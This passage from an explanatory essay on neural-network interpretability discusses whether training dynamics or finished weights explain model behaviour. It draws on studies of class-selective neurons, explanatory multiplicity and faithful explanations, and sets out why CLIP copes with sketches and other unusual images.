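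In one of her examples, words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have similar vectors inside a language model. The model may have learned that sentences consist of nested phrases, or it may only have learned that words like "football" and "match" often occur together. Both explanations fit the finished model. The order of learning helps to decide between them. Some language models learn short-range links first, then learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases, which favours the nested-phrase explanation.

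Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between asking why a model gave an output and asking why it developed that behaviour. They describe a study in which language models suddenly developed an internal structure that reflected grammar, and soon afterwards became much better at difficult grammatical tasks. The researchers changed when the structure appeared during training and confirmed that the structure led to the improvement. Watching the original run would have shown only that the improvement came after the structure. Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions, whether the analyst studies training or a finished model.

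She also accepts that a finished model is enough to support simpler claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information is still accessible in a layer. Many findings about CLIP are claims like these. For instance, an engineer defending CLIP against typographic attacks needs to know which attention heads carry written words to the output, but not when those heads formed.

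### Some structure is left over from early training

A structure may also have lost the function it once had, as the human tailbone did. The best-studied candidates are class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index:

$$
SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}+\epsilon}
$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of $(3-1)/(3+1)=0.5$.

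Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether class-selective neurons help networks classify images. They added the average class-selectivity index to the training loss, which let them train networks with more or less selective neurons. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by over 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

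The researchers chose to intervene on training because switching off neurons in a finished network would not have shown whether the network had to develop such neurons. Switching off a neuron shows only the effect of removing it from a network that developed with it in place, and other neurons may compensate for the loss.

Networks can manage without class-selective neurons, but they may learn them because these neurons help early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 classifiers through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off. Switching off the selective neurons in these layers generally did more damage in the early epochs than later.

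The team then suppressed selectivity in the early and middle layers. Doing this from the very start of training made the final networks significantly less accurate, but accuracy was almost normal when suppression began after one to five epochs. They conclude that selective neurons help the network at the start of training and later remain as a leftover. They don't know how the neurons help, but late layers may at first use selective features in earlier layers as a crude shortcut, since early and late layers have unusually similar representations at that stage.

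Mildly suppressing selective neurons during training improved performance on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and strong suppression from the start harmed it on ImageNet. Saphra oversimplifies this research in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) by saying that performance improves if one prevents selective neurons from developing.

The finding has an exception in the last group of layers, where selectivity stayed high throughout training and switching off selective neurons always did more damage than switching off random ones. OpenAI studied multimodal neurons in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, so this research gives little reason to dismiss the Spider-Man neuron as a leftover. CLIP also trains on captions rather than classes, and nobody in these studies tested whether it goes through a similar early phase.

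Ranadive and colleagues found that switching off selective neurons in the early and middle layers of fully trained networks did less harm than switching off random ones. An analyst with only the final weights could therefore discover that these neurons matter little now, but not that they mattered in the first epoch.

### One model is one sample

Suppose every boat in a set of training photographs is on water. One network might recognise boats only by their hulls, another only by the water, and a third by both equally. All three would be equally accurate on similar photographs. Their scores for a boat on a trailer would be 1, 0 and 0.5. Chance factors in training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples, may determine which network emerges.

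Two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory explanations for the same input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this and calls it explanatory multiplicity. Each explanation can be correct for its own model, but we can't infer from either one how models trained this way work in general. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, so they have an interest in showing that explaining ordinary models is unreliable.

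The final weights may not even show whether two networks really found different solutions. Saphra's co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds and found that they fell into clusters, which handled unfamiliar texts differently. One cluster might just have been slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. Checkpoints showed that some runs did move to the better cluster, but others got stuck.

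How much training runs differ depends on the level of description. Biderman and colleagues discuss research by Tigges and colleagues, who followed mechanisms in language models across checkpoints and model sizes. The overall mechanisms stayed consistent, but the individual neurons involved changed considerably. A statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may therefore be true of only one run, even if most runs produce some set of neurons that does the same job.

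Components with the same role also seem to recur across CLIP models. Hufe and colleagues could decode written words from the later layers of all five OpenCLIP models they tested, and Gentile and colleagues found colour heads in models of three sizes. However, models that share training data could share these roles because of the data rather than because CLIP training always produces them. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's Trump neurons, which appeared in every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined.

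Variation between runs can also provide evidence that a single finished model can't. If two properties rise and fall together across many networks that differ only in their random seed, they are probably connected. Biderman and colleagues report that Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models behaved on unfamiliar inputs.

Multiplicity is less of a problem for someone who has to rely on one particular model. A hospital that uses a medical CLIP model needs to know whether that model relies on the colour of the skin around a lesion, even if another training run might have produced a model that relies on something else. Multiplicity limits how far this finding generalises to other runs, but it doesn't affect whether the finding is true of the hospital's model.

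### Ordinary training does not make explanations valid

Madsen and colleagues mainly object that ordinary training rewards a network only for good predictions. Many explanation methods depend on the network having parts that match human concepts or responding sensibly when part of its input is missing, and training doesn't reward either.

They set two conditions for a faithful explanation. One is agreement, which means that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input:

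$$
|\Delta\ell_y-\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y|\le\xi
$$

Here $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change in the score for output $y$, $\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y$ is the change the explanation predicts, and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. If a heat map implies that hiding a word will lower the score by 2.0 but the score falls by 0.5, the error is 1.5. The other condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for such changes to its input. Blacking out patches of a photograph violates this condition if the model was trained only on whole photographs.

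Their own language model, Steerling-8B, has both conditions built in. It learns by filling in masked words, so a missing word is a familiar input. Just before the output, it also has a layer of concepts, and the score for each possible word is exactly a sum:

$$
\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)
$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

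Even this design guarantees only some explanations. Madsen and colleagues point out that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution to the score would still be correct, but its label would be incomplete. The layers that calculate the concepts are also about as hard to understand as those in any other transformer.

On this argument, explanations of ordinary models may be correct, but they come without a guarantee. Madsen and colleagues accept that each method can succeed in principle. An analyst can also test whether an explanation agrees with a frozen model by using it to predict the effect of a change and then making that change. Choosing changes that leave the input looking normal avoids unfamiliar inputs. For example, Dreyer and colleagues reddened photographs of skin lesions, and Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with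 another.

### The case for studying finished models

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend the search for explanations inside trained networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a network able to handle new examples must have picked up some of the structure of its training data, so the steps by which it turns an input into an output are already an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract.

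On this view, an explanation has to describe the steps between input and output as well as predict the right outputs, and the values it predicts at each layer should closely match the network's real activations. Two programs that sort a list by different procedures give the same output, but a description of one would be a false explanation of the other. This standard doesn't refer to training, so an explanation can meet it even if nobody knows how the network came to work that way.

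Ayonrinde and Jaburi also stress that conditions for experiments are good, because researchers can observe every activation exactly, repeat any experiment and change any part of the network as precisely as they like. But complete access does not guarantee understanding. The whole programme depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the procedures such networks learn. They also acknowledge that some networks may rely on memorised answers or a collection of unreliable rules of thumb.

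Saphra doubts that experiments on finished models are enough. If switching off a neuron makes a language model bad at French, the neuron might represent French, or it might interact so strongly with the rest of the network that removing it disrupts many things. Better experiments can reduce this difficulty without any knowledge of training. Testing other languages would show whether the damage is specific to French, and removing random neurons would show how much damage to expect from removing any neuron. Liu and colleagues used the second control for CLIP's text-carrying heads.

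There is also a practical reason to study finished models: people already use the released CLIP models, and a theory of how to train future models won't make those safer. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists research on how models learn as one of six orientations in the field, alongside work on specific safety tasks and attempts to explain a network completely.

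### Why CLIP copes with unusual images

Researchers have trained new models to study why CLIP is robust. ImageNet classifiers typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP also does much better on sketches and other artistic images. Anyone with the finished model can measure this advantage, but CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, and any of them could be the cause.

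Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate the possible causes. Since a more accurate model usually does better on unusual images as well, they used a measure called effective robustness:

$$
\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)
$$

The first term is the accuracy of model $f$ on the unusual images. The function $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy on those images of an ordinary ImageNet classifier that does as well as $f$ on ImageNet itself. The table shows how Fang and colleagues assessed each possible cause.

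| Possible cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Random subsets of the same data, in earlier studies | Accuracy changed, but effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier trained on the same images | Similar effective robustness |
| Wording of the prompts | Over 100 tests with different templates and class names | No real gain |
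| Contrastive loss | Image-only contrastive models trained on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
| Choice of training images | Models trained on ImageNet and on photographs from Flickr | Clearly higher with the Flickr images |

Only the question about prompts could be answered with a finished CLIP model alone. Testing the role of captions required images with both class labels and natural text, so the team traced 463,622 ImageNet images back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. A ResNet-50 CLIP model trained on these image-text pairs had no more effective robustness (robustness beyond what accuracy predicts) than a classifier trained on the same images with labels. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

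This CLIP model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so a benefit of captions could easily have gone unnoticed on the sketches. A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. The team took an image encoder trained on these images without their captions and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the unusual images, while CLIP reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The classifier still got its labels from captions, but it had no text encoder and used nothing else from them.

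Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to collect varied images without hand labelling. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of image styles. More variety made both more robust, but CLIP consistently did better. Image variety therefore seems to be the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but probably not the only one.

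### Which property of the images matters

Web collections might simply contain pictures that closely resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified about 35% of sketches that had nothing similar in the training data, and up to 69% of those that had near-duplicates there. An analyst with the finished model and its training data might well have concluded that similarity explains most of CLIP's success.

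The team then tested this by retraining. They combined ImageNet with a reduced LAION set of 200 million pairs and removed the 8.3 million pairs whose images resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the retrained model still had an effective robustness of about 31 points. Close matches helped, but much less than one would expect from the correlation.

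Removing close matches to six test sets left many other sketches in the data. If a test set included a sketch of a dog, for example, the training set could still contain sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were drawings, paintings or other artistic renditions. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to recognise renditions and used it to select 57 million natural images from LAION. A CLIP model trained only on these did noticeably worse on renditions. So CLIP's success with sketches depends heavily on having seen artistic images, though not necessarily close copies of the test images.

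Kempf and colleagues examined this dependence more closely by training small CLIP models on mostly natural images plus different sets of artistic ones, then testing each model on sketches of the same classes. The models had to choose from all the classes in DomainNet, a collection that shows the same objects in several styles.

| Artistic images added to the training data | Accuracy on the test sketches, % |
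|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles and sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3 |

Other styles helped a lot, even without any sketches, although they included Quickdraw, a set of simple doodles that resemble sketches. Surprisingly, adding sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that when the training sketches show only certain classes, the model may learn a shortcut and favour those classes for any sketch. Adding sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers avoided this problem and raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points.

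The team also found that when a model generalized well to a new combination of class and style, it shared more of its intermediate features between styles. Quickdraw was the main failure, and the models shared few features and little computation between it and other styles. This analysis used the same kinds of method that people apply to frozen models, but it was more informative than usual because the team could compare models whose training data differed in known ways.

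Variety of style doesn't explain why CLIP recognises some subjects better than others. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five public training sets. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

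Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples of a concept, so each gain of the same size required multiplying that number by the same factor. If accuracy were 30% for concepts with 1,000 examples and 40% for those with 10,000, one would expect 50% only at 100,000. The pattern remained after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared with entirely synthetic training data.

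The main comparison, however, is between different concepts, and common concepts may also be easier to recognise or have clearer names. To measure the effect of frequency itself, researchers would have to train models on different numbers of examples of the same concept.

None of these studies retrained OpenAI's CLIP on altered versions of its own data, because the data are private. The explanation of its robustness is therefore an inference from similar models. The inference is fairly strong because the influence of the training images appears across several datasets and architectures.

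### What outsiders can do

People without access to the original training run can still investigate a model's origins, most easily by applying the same analysis to CLIP models trained on different data. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the OpenCLIP version have the same architecture, so an analyst could check whether both have heads for the same properties. A head that appears in both is less likely to be a peculiarity of one dataset. If it appears in only one, the cause may be the data, the random seed or the training settings. Comparing several models per dataset would help separate these explanations.

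Public datasets can also help with models whose data are private. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies are strongly correlated across web datasets, even those collected and filtered differently. Counts from LAION are therefore a reasonable first estimate of which concepts were rare in OpenAI's captions. They are less useful for a specific odd association, such as the one between kimonos and dolls, which might depend on a few thousand captions found in only one dataset.

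Training small models gives stronger evidence because the researcher decides what differs between them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained each of their ViT-B/32 models in several days on one machine with eight GPUs, far less computing than OpenAI's largest models needed. To learn why CLIP treats "$$$" as a sign of a piggy bank, a researcher could train one model on ordinary captioned images and another on the same data with all images containing dollar signs removed. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether the difference between the models exceeds normal variation. The result might not hold for much larger models, but it would give a specific prediction to test on them.

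Fine-tuning is the only stage of training that almost anyone can observe in full. An analyst can save as many checkpoints as needed, repeat the process with different seeds and compare the weights before and after. Barez and colleagues treat such comparisons between models as a separate research area, called model diffing. The method is well suited to finding where a new behaviour came from, such as a medical version of CLIP's reliance on skin colour. It can't show much about how CLIP's basic features first formed, because fine-tuning seems mostly to reuse them. Studying their formation requires checkpoints from full training runs, such as those from Nezhurina and colleagues.
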